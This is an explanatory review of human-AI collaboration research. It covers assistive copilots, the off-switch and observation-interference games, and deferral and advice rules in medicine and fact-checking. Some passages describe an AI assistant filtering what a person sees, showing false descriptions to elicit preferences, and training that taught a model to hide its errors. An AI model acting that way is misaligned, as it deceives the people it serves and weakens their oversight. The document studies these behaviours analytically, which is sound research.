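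Companies are developing robots that take commands from brain signals. TechNode's *BrainCo demos thought-controlled robots at WAIC 2026* (2026) describes a Chinese company's demonstration of a robot controlled through a headset. A demonstration shows that such a system can work, but not how much it helps users.

### When assistance gets in the way

A copilot may block a goal its designers did not foresee. Suppose a lander pilot wants to fly low over the ground to inspect something. If the pilot's action is worse than the copilot's for all nine landing sites, the selective copilot will override the pilot every time. The rule protects a pilot heading for an unlikely site on the list, but not one whose goal is missing from it. McMahan and colleagues replaced the list with made-up goals near the arm's current position, and the copilot still helped or did no harm in most of their arm tests.

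Schaff and Walter's copilot has no list of goals, but it can cause similar trouble when a pilot has a good reason to break the general rule. For example, the pilot might want to crash a failing drone in an empty field before it reaches a crowd. A switch to turn off the assistance would help in both cases, if the pilot has time to use it.

Assistance can also weaken the pilot's sense of control. Reddy and colleagues' participants found that the copilot helped them avoid crashes, but that it was somewhat inconsistent and steadied the craft too aggressively, which slowed its descent. When McMahan and colleagues asked participants how much their inputs had affected the craft's path, ratings for the selective copilot were similar to those for flying alone and significantly higher than those for the constant copilot. Losing this sense of control is unpleasant, and it also makes it harder for pilots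 to correct their next movement, because they cannot tell which earlier movements were their own.

People also change how they steer once they have help, as the drone pilots did when they let go of the controls. A copilot that trained with a different kind of pilot can then do more harm than good. In Schaff and Walter's drone simulation, a pilot that often made random errors reached the target 77% of the time alone. Its success rate rose to 92% with a copilot that had trained with the same kind of pilot, but fell below 1% with one that had trained with a slow-reacting pilot. The mismatched copilot reduced crashes from 21% to 7.5%, but it steadied the drone so strongly that the pilot could hardly fly it anywhere.

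For their tests with people, Schaff and Walter recorded novices flying without help, trained a model to imitate each one, and switched between these models while training the copilot. This prepares the copilot for different people, but not for how they will adapt to it. Schaff and Walter leave that problem to future work, as do Reddy and colleagues.

### An assistant with the same aims

A copilot may obstruct the pilot because its reward differs from what the pilot wants, but some of the same behaviour can appear when the two have the same aims and differ only in what they see. Theorists study the second case with an *assistance game*, in which a person and an AI assistant receive the same reward but only the person knows what earns it. The assistant has to learn this from what the person does.

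*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes such a game to find when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the person to decide. Suppose the robot's information makes it equally likely that the action is worth +10 or −10 to the person. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, the same as switching off. Waiting is worth 5 on average, because the person will allow a good action and stop a bad one. So the robot does best to wait, provided it is uncertain about what the person wants and the person is reasonably rational.

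The argument also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files, and the assistant has obtained code to do it. The person knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy, which works only on 1.0, or modern, which works only on 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

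| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a person with version 1.0 expects −1 on average from running the code and refuses, while a person with version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. The average over all four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The person and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only when the code is modern. Their average is then (3 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The gain comes entirely from the 3 points that a person with version 1.0 would have missed by refusing to run the code for fear of a crash. A person who knows the assistant's policy can also tell from being asked that the code is modern.

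Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant loses nothing by always asking the person if its observations add nothing to the person's, and that it never needs to ask if the person's observations add nothing to its own. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the best assistant ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best assistant always asks if the person can see only the first digit of the version number. If the person can see both digits, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to 1.33.

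These results assume that the person is rational, that asking carries no penalty, that there is only one decision, and that both sides know the rules of the game. They also assume that the numbers in the table include everything that matters. If the person cares about something the numbers omit, such as having the final say, they might not choose the policy with the highest score.

### Why an assistant might hide information

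An assistant may also affect what the person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines an action as interfering with observation if it leaves the person less informed than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. The paper shows that even an assistant that shares the person's aims may have reasons to interfere.

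An assistant may have no way to share what it knows except by changing what the person sees. Suppose a person asks a computer which versions of a package are available, and only the assistant knows which of them are compatible with the other software. If the assistant cannot send a message, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. The person then picks one that works. A person who knows this policy also learns from the shorter list which versions are compatible.

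The assistant may also interfere to learn what a person prefers. Suppose a person has to choose between two general-purpose computers, and the assistant must later choose for them between a general-purpose computer and one built for graphics. If the person sees accurate descriptions, their choice won't reveal which kind they prefer. If the assistant makes one of the two look like a graphics computer, the choice will reveal it. This is harder to accept than a filtered list, because the person decides based on false information.

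People's mistakes can create a reason to interfere even when neither side has private information. Suppose one of two settings is better, by either 1 point or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact difference, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so its reader expects a difference of 4. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model in which people choose correctly more often when more is at stake:

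chance of the right choice = e^d / (e^d + 1), where d is the expected difference

With the summary, the person is right 98.2% of the time and gains 3.93 on average. With the manual, the person gains 3.86 on average and is right 73.1% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9% when it is 7. The summary's advantage is small and depends heavily on the model. A real person who had read which setting was better would probably choose it even if the difference were small.

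An assistant with no private information never needs to interfere if the person responds as well as possible. In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, an installation works half the time, and the computer's log is off. Running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running it would average −0.5, so the person skips it. If the assistant turns the log on, the person can run the experiment only after a success, which raises the average to 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors, whereas in Lang and colleagues' similar example, training on a rater's judgments taught the model to hide them.

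### What communication can repair

If the assistant in the file example could tell the person which type of code it had, the person could refuse both bad combinations. The average would rise to (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and the assistant could always wait. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can report everything it observes, the other can make all the decisions without worsening the result. An organisation that wants to keep a person in charge therefore needs the assistant to report to the person, rather than the other way round.

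Limited messages have less predictable effects. Allowing more messages never lowers the best possible result, but it can make the best assistant consult the person less. Garber and colleagues construct cases where adding a single message makes an assistant switch from always waiting for the person to almost never waiting.

Communication also removes some of the assistant's reasons to interfere with what the person sees. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant that can tell the person everything it knows does not need to filter the list of packages. If the person can also report their preferences, the assistant does not need the false menu. Communication does not remove the reason to prefer the short summary, because that reason comes from how the person handles the information.

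These proofs assume that communicating takes no effort and that the other side understands every message. Emmons and colleagues expect both assumptions to fail at times, since reading takes effort and people and AI systems may misunderstand each other. A pilot in the middle of a landing has almost no time for messages, so the most useful ones may have to come earlier. A pilot who names the landing site before the descent gives the copilot the main fact it lacks. If the pilot also knows when the copilot will override a command, the pilot can treat an unexpected movement as evidence of an unseen danger.

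## Combining two predictions and dividing the cases

A pilot and a copilot respond to each other throughout a flight, but many other decisions happen once per case. For those, an organisation can collect a judgment from both the model and the expert, then use a fixed rule either to merge the two judgments or to assign each case to the model or the expert.

### When an average beats both sides

Suppose a model and a doctor each estimate how many days a patient will stay in hospital. The model typically misses by 1 day and the doctor by 2, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Their average squared errors are therefore 1 and 4. If the errors are unrelated, the midpoint of the two estimates has an average squared error of (1 + 4) / 4 = 1.25, which is worse than the model alone. Giving the doctor's estimate a weight of only 20% lowers it to 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8, which is better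 than either. Some weight on the doctor helps whenever

correlation between the errors < model's typical error / doctor's typical error

which is 0.5 here. If the doctor and the model tend to misjudge the same patients in the same direction, the correlation may be higher than that, and then adding the doctor's estimate only adds noise.

This gain arises because one side's overestimate can offset the other's underestimate. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, assume that errors do not offset each other, so the combined loss for each kind of case lies between the human's loss and the model's. A fixed weight then cannot beat both sides, because the overall loss is a weighted average of their losses. The combination can beat both only if the weight changes from one kind of case to another and each side is better on some kinds of case.

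In the paper's example, a doctor and a model grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5 for two equally common groups of patients. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the model by 0.50. The doctor may know things from talking to the patient that the model does not.

| Doctor's error (group 1, group 2) | Model's error | Weight on the doctor | Combined error | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
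| 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 90%, 10% | 0.94, 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 25%, 75% | 0.51, 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 25%, 75% | 0.44, 0.46 | 0.45 |

With the weights in the top row, the combination relies on the wrong side in each group and does worse than either. Reversing that mistake is still not enough to beat the model. The combination beats both sides only in the bottom row, where the weights are the same as in the middle row but the doctor and the model differ more. When the model is the better side on average, the exact condition is

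(H − A) × average of w < Cov(w, a − h)

where H and A are the average losses of the human and the model, w is the weight on the human, and a − h is how much worse the model is than the human on that kind of case. The left side is 0.125 in all three rows. The right side is 0.10 in the middle row and 0.175 in the bottom one.

Donahue and colleagues also prove that, under their assumption, a combination that beats both the human and the model cannot leave every group better off than with the human alone. If it did, the model would have to be better than the human for every group, and the human would be unnecessary. In the bottom row, the error for group 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.46. Leaving that group entirely to the doctor would avoid the harm, but the group would gain nothing, like the profile A patients in the clinic.

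### Why calibrated forecasts are not enough

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) shows that no rule can determine which side to trust from how confident each side is, even if both are calibrated. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions where each side gives a calibrated probability and would answer "yes" by itself if that probability were above 50%. A combining rule is any fixed function that turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no. The paper calls a rule *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the worse of the two sides in every situation.

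The theorem states that every reliable rule always follows the same side, with two exceptions. The rule may do something else when a side gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. When the side it follows gives exactly 50%, the rule may give either answer, as long as it always gives the same one. This result is stronger than the version Campagner and colleagues cite, because the rule here has a forecast for every case, not only each side's overall accuracy.

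A small example, built with the recipe in their proof, shows how averaging fails.

| Doctor's forecast | Model's forecast | Patients | How many are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 3 | 3 |
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| 0% | 10% | 27 | 0 |

Another 32 patients follow the same pattern with the doctor's and the model's forecasts exchanged. Both the doctor and the model are calibrated. For example, in the table, 3 of the 5 patients to whom the doctor gives 60% are ill, as are 3 of the 30 to whom the model gives 10%. Over all 64 patients, the doctor and the model each make 5 errors alone. Averaging 60% and 10% gives 35%, so it predicts that all six patients with that pair of forecasts are healthy, but all six are ill. Using the more confident forecast gives the same result.

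Answering "yes" to that pair would be correct in this example but wrong in others. Another group could have 18 healthy patients with forecasts of 60% and 10%, 27 ill patients with 60% and 100%, and 2 ill patients with 100% and 10%, plus another 47 patients with the same results but the two sides' forecasts swapped. Both sides are still calibrated, and each alone makes 20 errors among the 94 patients. A rule that answers "yes" whenever either side does makes 36 errors.

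Because the forecasts are identical in the two examples, we can learn what a 60% and a 10% mean together only from past cases where both sides gave a forecast and the outcome is known. A rule fitted to such records would make no errors in either example. Peng and colleagues note that independent judgments would also help, but an organisation can rarely guarantee that a person and a model are independent. Their exception for certainty allows one side to decide while the other corrects only obvious mistakes, as when a machine makes the line calls in tennis. The theorem concerns the share of correct answers. If the measure is squared error instead, the error of a simple average is never larger than that of the worse forecast, but it may be larger than that of the better one.

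### Errors that offset each other

Records of both sides' forecasts may not exist yet, for example when a scientist asks a new language model which experiments are likely to work. Byun and Wilder study what the scientist must assume to be sure of benefiting from the model. The scientist knows how accurate their own forecasts are and can easily see how the model's forecasts differ from them, but doesn't know how accurate the model's forecasts are.

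Their method removes from the model's forecast whatever the scientist's own forecast already predicts, and then adds a small multiple of the remainder to the scientist's forecast. This helps only if the remainder points towards the truth. When two forecasts move together, the cause may be the truth or a shared mistake. If the errors are negatively correlated, shared mistakes cannot explain the agreement, so an informative model must have something to add. If they are positively correlated, an improvement is guaranteed only when

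covariance of the errors < δ × (share of the variation in the human's forecasts that is error)

where δ is the smallest covariance between the model's forecasts and the truth that the scientist is prepared to assume. With δ at 0.5, a scientist whose forecasts are 20% error can tolerate an error covariance of up to 0.1, and one whose forecasts are 4% error can tolerate only 0.02. A good forecaster therefore needs a model whose mistakes are nearly unrelated to their own. The guarantee is also weaker than complementarity, because it promises to beat the human alone and not the model.

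The two benchmarks Byun and Wilder examined mostly fall on the difficult side. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, the errors of people and of a language model had a correlation of 0.963. On forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.216. The design gave neither the people nor the model private information. Byun and Wilder tried several prompts to make the model think differently from people, such as asking for contrarian reasoning. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task gave a negative correlation, −0.338 on the social science experiments, and the squared error of the human forecasts then fell by about 6%. Newer models have overtaken the ones tested, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, but greater accuracy alone would not make a model's remaining errors different from people's.

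### The model's uncertainty is not enough

Under a deferral rule, only one side decides each case, so the organisation doesn't have to pay for both judgments. Researchers call the task of training such a rule *learning to defer*. As *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) sets out, handing a case to the expert is worthwhile when

expected loss of the model − expected loss of the expert > cost of asking

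The simplest rule gives the expert the cases where the model is least certain. This rule uses only the model's expected loss, and the expert may be just as uncertain about the same cases. For example, suppose a hospital has three equally common kinds of scan, and a radiologist has time to read a third of all the scans.

| Kind of scan | Model right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 60% | 55% |
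| Unusual anatomy | 70% | 95% |
| Routine | 90% | 85% |

The model alone is right 73.3% of the time. If the radiologist reads the blurred scans, where the model is least certain, accuracy falls to 71.7%. If the radiologist reads the scans with unusual anatomy, accuracy rises to 81.7%.

Hidden confounding can make the model's confidence even more misleading. In the clinic, a model trained on the old files predicts 82% survival in profile A if nobody is treated and 80% in profile B if everyone is. A rule that gives the doctor the patients with lower predicted survival would assign profile B to the doctor and profile A to the model. Survival would then be 70% in each profile, compared with 79.5% overall under the opposite division.

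### Training the model and the rule together

An organisation can train the model first and then fit a deferral rule around it, or it can train both at once, which allows a simple model to specialise. Suppose a model can apply only one cut-off to a blood test, and half of the patients are older. A low cut-off is right for 95% of younger patients and 65% of older ones, a high one is right for 65% and 95%, and a middle one is right for 82% of both. A doctor is right for 70% of younger patients and 90% of older ones. If the model is trained first to be as accurate as possible across all patients, it will use the middle cut-off, and deferring older patients to the doctor will give an overall accuracy of 86%. If both are trained at once, the model can use the low cut-off for younger patients and leave older ones to the doctor, which raises overall accuracy to 92.5%.

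A developer who trains the model alone will choose the middle cut-off, because its 82% accuracy is better than the 80% average of the others. Handing the older patients to the doctor afterwards raises accuracy to 86%. Training the model and the handoff together leads to the low cut-off, which would be poor for older patients, but the doctor handles all of them, so accuracy reaches 92.5%.

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, compared the two approaches on image labels from 18 online workers, deducting 0.3 points for each human decision. The workers scored 53.8 and the model 66.5. Pairing them scored 77.1 when the rule for dividing the cases was added later, and 79.2 with joint training. With a larger network, the model scored 77.7 and the two kinds of pair scored 86.3 and 86.4. Joint training therefore made little difference once the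 model was flexible enough not to need to specialise. The workers and the model saw the same images, so these gains came from differences in skill.

The rule can also choose between experts. In a second dataset, five workers labelled pieces of text with accuracies from 64% to 93%. With no penalty for using human decisions, the model was right on about 77% of 300 test items and a worker picked at random on 83%. A jointly trained pair that could not choose between workers also reached 83%. A pair that could choose between them reached 90% and never used the weakest worker. Always asking the best worker would have done slightly better, if that worker had time to label every item.

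### When only the chosen action has an outcome

In most studies of deferral, the right answer is known for every past case. A clinic knows only what followed the treatment that the doctor chose. Gao and colleagues therefore train the model and the rule to maximise an estimate of the reward, averaged over past cases:

d(x) × (r − C) + (1 − d(x)) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × r

d(x) is the chance that the rule sends a case with record x to the expert, r is the reward that followed the expert's action a, and C is the cost of the expert's time. The fraction compares how often the model would choose that action with how often the expert did. The records already show the result for cases sent to the expert. For the others, the formula gives more weight to patients who received the treatment the model would choose.

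In profile B of the clinic, the doctor treats half of the patients. The survival estimate for a model that treats everyone gives each treated patient a weight of 2 and ignores the others, so it is 0.5 × 2 × 0.80 = 0.80. This is correct and higher than the doctor's 0.70, so the rule assigns profile B to the model. But in profile A, the same calculation gives the misleading 0.82 for a model that treats nobody, so the rule assigns these patients to the model too.

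The method fails there because it assumes no hidden confounding. Gao and colleagues point out that this assumption rules out experts with useful side information. Gao and Yin's later method replaces the assumption with a worst-case bound.

*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) keeps the assumption but deals with two other gaps in the records. If experts always make the same choice for some kind of case, the records can't show what the alternative would have done, so the method treats the alternative as worse. This is sensible when the habit reflects knowledge, such as a legal duty to remove a certain kind of post, but it would also preserve an untested habit that all the experts share. If a new case looks unlike anything in the training data, the method sends it to a person, on the view that people adapt better to unfamiliar cases.

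### Asking a person about part of a case

An organisation can also divide a single case, so that a person judges only some aspects of it. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, work out which aspects those should be. In a simplified version of their formula, asking about one aspect is worth

(effect on the outcome)² × (variation in human judgments that the AI's scores cannot predict)

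The size of the disagreement between a human and an AI is therefore a poor guide to when to ask the human. If an AI always rates a paper's originality two points too high, a program can subtract two points without asking a person. A person's view is much more useful when the AI gives nearly every paper the same mark.

The formula was tested on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, with each paper assessed on ten aspects such as clarity and originality. GPT-5-mini scored the papers, and another program extracted the human judgments from the reviews. These were used to predict the average reviewer score on a 10-point scale. Predictions from GPT-5-mini's scores alone missed by about 0.70 points. Using all ten human judgments without the AI gave an error of 0.481, and combining the AI's scores with human judgments on just three aspects (evidence, originality and significance)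 gave 0.475. Choosing the aspects where the program predicted the most disagreement gave clearly worse results.

These numbers are probably optimistic, because the human judgments came from the same reviews as the scores. When Tan and colleagues instead predicted other reviewers' scores, asking about three aspects still closed 89–95% of the gap between using the AI alone and using everything. The formula never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned it. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always judge such aspects, whether or not the formula selects them.

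The formula needs past data on how well the AI does on each aspect. For organisations without this data, *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) offers a method that learns where the AI is unreliable while spending a fixed budget for human checks.

### Mammograms and fact-checking

Google DeepMind (2023) described CoDoC, a deferral system for medical images. It learns at which AI confidence scores the clinicians are more likely to be right, using past cases that include the score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. Peng and colleagues' theorem requires this kind of joint record. On past British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two specialists, without missing more cancers, and would have cut the clinicians' work by two thirds. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false alarms by 5–15% with three of five commercial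 AI systems. The AI saw only the images, while the clinicians may have known more about the patients. The results come from simulations on old records, which assume that clinicians would read the remaining cases as they had before.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a related arrangement by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and that one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 while two read those scored 10. The radiologists also saw the AI's output, so they had all the information the AI had.

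Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

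Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that radiologists had 44% less reading to do and that screening found 29% more cancers. The 12% fall in cancers between screenings is less certain than the AusDoc headline suggests, since the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the rate was not more than 20% higher, and it did. This is strong evidence that the arrangement is better than the old one, but not that the AI and radiologists are complementary, because no group had its mammograms read by the AI alone. Every woman still had at least one human reader, so in effect the rule decided who needed a second.

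*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) did compare all three. The task, set at Google DeepMind, was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by an AI model was accurate. Both the AI rater and the human raters could search the web, so neither had private information. The AI rater answered 50 times for each sentence, and its confidence was the share of answers that matched the most common one. People rated the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less.

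| Who rates | All sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of human raters | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people for the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

Human accuracy also fell on the sentences that were hard for the AI, but by much less, so a rule based only on the AI's confidence worked. The researchers picked the 62% cut-off because it did best on these same sentences, so the reported result is slightly inflated, though cut-offs over a fairly wide range also beat the AI alone. Showing the human raters the evidence the AI found raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

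### When the rule changes the expert's work

A deferral rule relies on estimates of how well the expert does, and using the rule can make those estimates wrong. Most visibly, the expert now receives mostly hard cases. In the rating study, people were right on about 82% of the sentences the rule kept for the AI and on 71.3% of those it gave to them. A manager who saw only the second figure might conclude that the raters had become worse, when they had only been given harder sentences.

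The experts' behaviour may change as well. Gao and colleagues expect people to decide much as before because they never interact with the model. Jain and colleagues object that research on deferral often treats human performance as fixed, even though the system that assigns cases can affect it. In their study, practice raised individual raters' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.7%. Dividing the sentences between the raters and the AI still helped, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%, but showing raters the AI's evidence no longer helped.

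Experts can also lose the context that made them valuable. If the clinic sent profile A patients to the doctor as charts on a screen, the doctor could not see the bedside sign and would do no better than the model. Overall survival would be 0.75, the same as without the doctor. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) presents a method that chooses both an expert and what extra information to give that expert in each case, by comparing the expected loss plus the cost of each combination. Such a method could send the doctor to the bedside for a profile A patient.

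When an expert leaves, the replacement may notice different things. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows the available experts to change and keeps updating the rule from the results. Such learning takes time in a small clinic, because if a new doctor could not recognise the bedside sign, the clinic would need results from roughly 170 profile A patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop in survival.

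Some changes never show up in the results. For example, if the clinic gives all profile B patients to the model, it will not find out that a new doctor is better with them, because the doctor never treats any. The usual remedy is to send a few cases to the other side at random. Tan and colleagues recommend a full human review of a random share of cases, which also provides fresh data for the rule. Sending one in twenty profile B patients to the current doctor would lead to about 2.5 more deaths per thousand patients at the clinic. Asking the doctor for an intended action while still following the model would take only the doctor's time, but the clinic would see only how these patients do with treatment, not how they would have done without it.

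## Advising an expert who makes the final decision

A deferral rule assigns each case to either the model or the expert, so the other's information about that case goes unused. An organisation can instead show the model's output to the expert and let the expert decide. Medicine usually works this way. Agarwal and colleagues note that the AI tools American regulators approve for clinical decisions typically support doctors rather than act alone.

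The expert has to combine the advice with information the model doesn't have, and people often do this badly. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that compared a person alone, an algorithm alone, and the person with the algorithm's help. The person with help did best in only 16.

### Counting the same evidence twice

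Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, or odds of 1 to 1. An X-ray finding multiplies the odds by 4 and a bedside sign halves them, so the odds should end at 4 × ½ = 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. A doctor who has seen both the X-ray and the sign reaches 67% without the model. The model receives only the X-ray, so it outputs 80%, or odds of 4 to 1.

If the doctor treats the model's 80% as fresh evidence, they multiply their own odds by 4 a second time and get 8 to 1, or 89%. If treatment is justified only above 75%, the doctor then treats a patient who should not be treated. The doctor had already used all the information behind the model's figure, so the figure should not have changed their estimate, even though the model did not misread the X-ray.

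The same multiplication would be correct for a doctor who had not seen the X-ray. That doctor would start from odds of 1 to 2 because of the bedside sign, multiply by 4, and get 67%. So a doctor needs to know what evidence the 80% is based on to know how to use it. Treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent is called *correlation neglect*.

### Averaging when the expert should adjust

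People can also go wrong by averaging the model's prediction with their own instead of adjusting it for information the model lacks. Suppose a model forecasts that a shop will sell 100 units of a product next week, but it has no information about a promotion that will sell 40 more. The planner knows about the promotion but is worse at reading past sales, and would forecast 120 alone. Averaging the two forecasts gives 110, while adding the 40 promotion sales to the model's forecast gives the right answer, 140.

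No other weighting would fix this, because every weighted average of 100 and 120 lies between them. The planner has to start from the model's 100 and add 40 for the promotion. In a week with no promotion, the planner has nothing to add and should accept the model's forecast. If the planner's own forecast that week were 80, averaging it with the model's 100 would give 90.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) describes a habit called *naive advice weighting*. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's, always using the same weight, whether or not they know something useful that the algorithm lacks. They therefore rely on the algorithm too much when their private information is valuable and too little when it is not. In an online experiment where participants saw an algorithm's predictions while predicting demand for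 20 products, this habit raised their prediction error by 20–61%.

Two further experiments tried to correct this habit. Telling people which features the algorithm used, which is possible even when how it works is hidden, lowered their error by 25%. Steering people away from averaging, so that they departed from the algorithm only because of their private information, lowered their error by 34%. The habit can therefore be changed, though an online forecasting task cannot show whether the improvement would last in a planner's daily work.

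People can add private information even without such help. In the house-price experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, participants who had a photograph of the house improved on the estimates of a model that had none. It is unclear from the results whether participants adjusted the model's price for what they saw or blended it with their own price, so some of the photograph's value may have gone unused.

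### Radiologists with and without advice

In the radiology experiment introduced at the start, Agarwal and colleagues varied whether radiologists saw the model's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which gave four conditions. In one part of the study, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients' cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case so that they would forget their earlier answers.

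The history improved the radiologists' estimates, as described earlier, but the model's predictions did not on average, even though the model was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, since seeing them shrank the average gap between their estimates and the model's by 18.3%. The predictions helped when the model was confident that a condition was absent. They made the estimates worse when the model gave a probability in the middle of the range, and when the radiologist, without help, had been confident that nothing was wrong.

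To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the radiologists' answers:

log-odds after advice = b × (evidence from the model) + d × (log-odds before advice)

An ideal decision-maker would have b and d both equal to 1 and would count as evidence only what the model adds to their own reading. The best-fitting version had b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, and it treated the model's evidence as independent of the radiologist's. The radiologists gave the model too little weight and counted shared evidence twice.

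In the example with the bedside sign, those weights would take the doctor from 67% to 73%. The two errors partly cancel, and the doctor correctly stays below the treatment threshold of 75%. If the model's 80% had instead come from a blood test the doctor had not seen, the right answer would be 89%, but the same weights would still give 73%. The doctor would wrongly withhold treatment, because the weights do not depend on where the model's evidence came from.

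Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the model too little weight wastes some of its benefit but cannot by itself make an expert's decisions worse than having no advice. Counting the same evidence twice can make them worse, and this explains why uncertain predictions did harm. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, and a cloudy patch on the X-ray raises the radiologist's estimate to 30%. The model also gives 30%, based on the same patch, so the radiologist should stay at 30%. But because 30% is well above the usual 10%, the radiologist would treat the prediction as further evidence of disease and, according to the fitted weights, move to about 40%.

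Averaged over all readings, the benefit and harm from the predictions roughly cancelled out. In about a quarter of readings, double-counting did not lead to overreaction, and the predictions moved radiologists' estimates 0.095 closer to the specialists' verdict on a scale from 0 to 1. In 52% of readings, radiologists were likely to move in the right direction but too far, and their estimates ended up 0.032 further from the verdict. In the remaining 22.5%, double-counting pushed them in the wrong direction, and their estimates ended up 0.042 further away.

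The radiologists' training explained that the model used only the X-ray, and they had to answer comprehension questions before they started. So telling experts which inputs a model uses may not be enough to stop them from counting shared evidence twice. Any model that uses the same X-ray as the radiologist creates the same problem, including newer models that are more accurate than this one, which dates from 2019.

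### Overconfidence among fact-checkers

A person may give a model too little weight because they distrust it or because they trust themselves too much. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, separated these two causes in an online experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true. They could search the web, and in some conditions they also saw an estimate from GPT-4o, a leading AI model in mid-2024, of the probability that each statement was true.

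When the AI was very confident, participants who saw its probability were right less often than the AI. They could have matched it by accepting its answer, so they must have overruled it too often. Almost all of the gap came from overconfidence in what they had found themselves, since they gave the AI's probability about the right weight.

The radiologists showed the reverse pattern. Alex Moehring, who worked on both studies, suggests in an interview (Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*) that radiologists learn over years of practice how far to trust their own reading but not how far to trust a model. If so, radiologists might benefit most from seeing how often the model is right, and the fact-checkers from seeing how often they themselves are wrong.

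The study also offers a way to choose who should decide. Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true, and V(x) the share of such statements that people classify correctly when they see x. If people alone would handle the statement worse than the AI, the organisation should not ask them. The best available accuracy is

max{ V(x), x, 1 − x }

where the three terms stand for leaving the statement to a person, declaring it true automatically, and declaring it false automatically. An organisation can estimate V from an ordinary trial in which people see the AI's figures, without testing every possible arrangement. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on how the rest of the system works. That assumption was not exactly true here, but the predicted accuracy of five arrangements came within 1.6 percentage points of the results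 in a second experiment.

The best arrangement let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with its probability for each. Hiding the probability made almost no difference. When a person had to make every decision, showing the probability helped, and a rough signal with three levels worked about as well as the exact number. When the researchers estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement still gave people some statements but was barely more accurate than full automation. The participants were not experts and had little information that an AI could not also find, whereas a doctor at the bedside has more to contribute.

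### When advice helps, harms or loses to automation

Amin and colleagues work out mathematically how much damage double-counting does. They use the model of small clues described earlier, where the doctor and the AI each report the average of the clues they have. The doctor knows how reliable each average is but treats the two as independent. Let τ_H be the number of clues the doctor has, τ_A the number the model has, and λ the information overlap. The starting estimate is worth τ₀ clues. The expected squared error of the advised doctor is then

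1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error the doctor would have if the clues were all different. The second is the penalty for overlap, which is zero when λ is zero.

Suppose a doctor has 10 clues and a starting estimate worth one clue, and already has three quarters of whatever clues the model has.

| Clues the model has | Doctor alone | Model alone | Advised doctor who double-counts | Advised doctor who combines perfectly |
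|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.091 | 0.200 | 0.093 | 0.088 |
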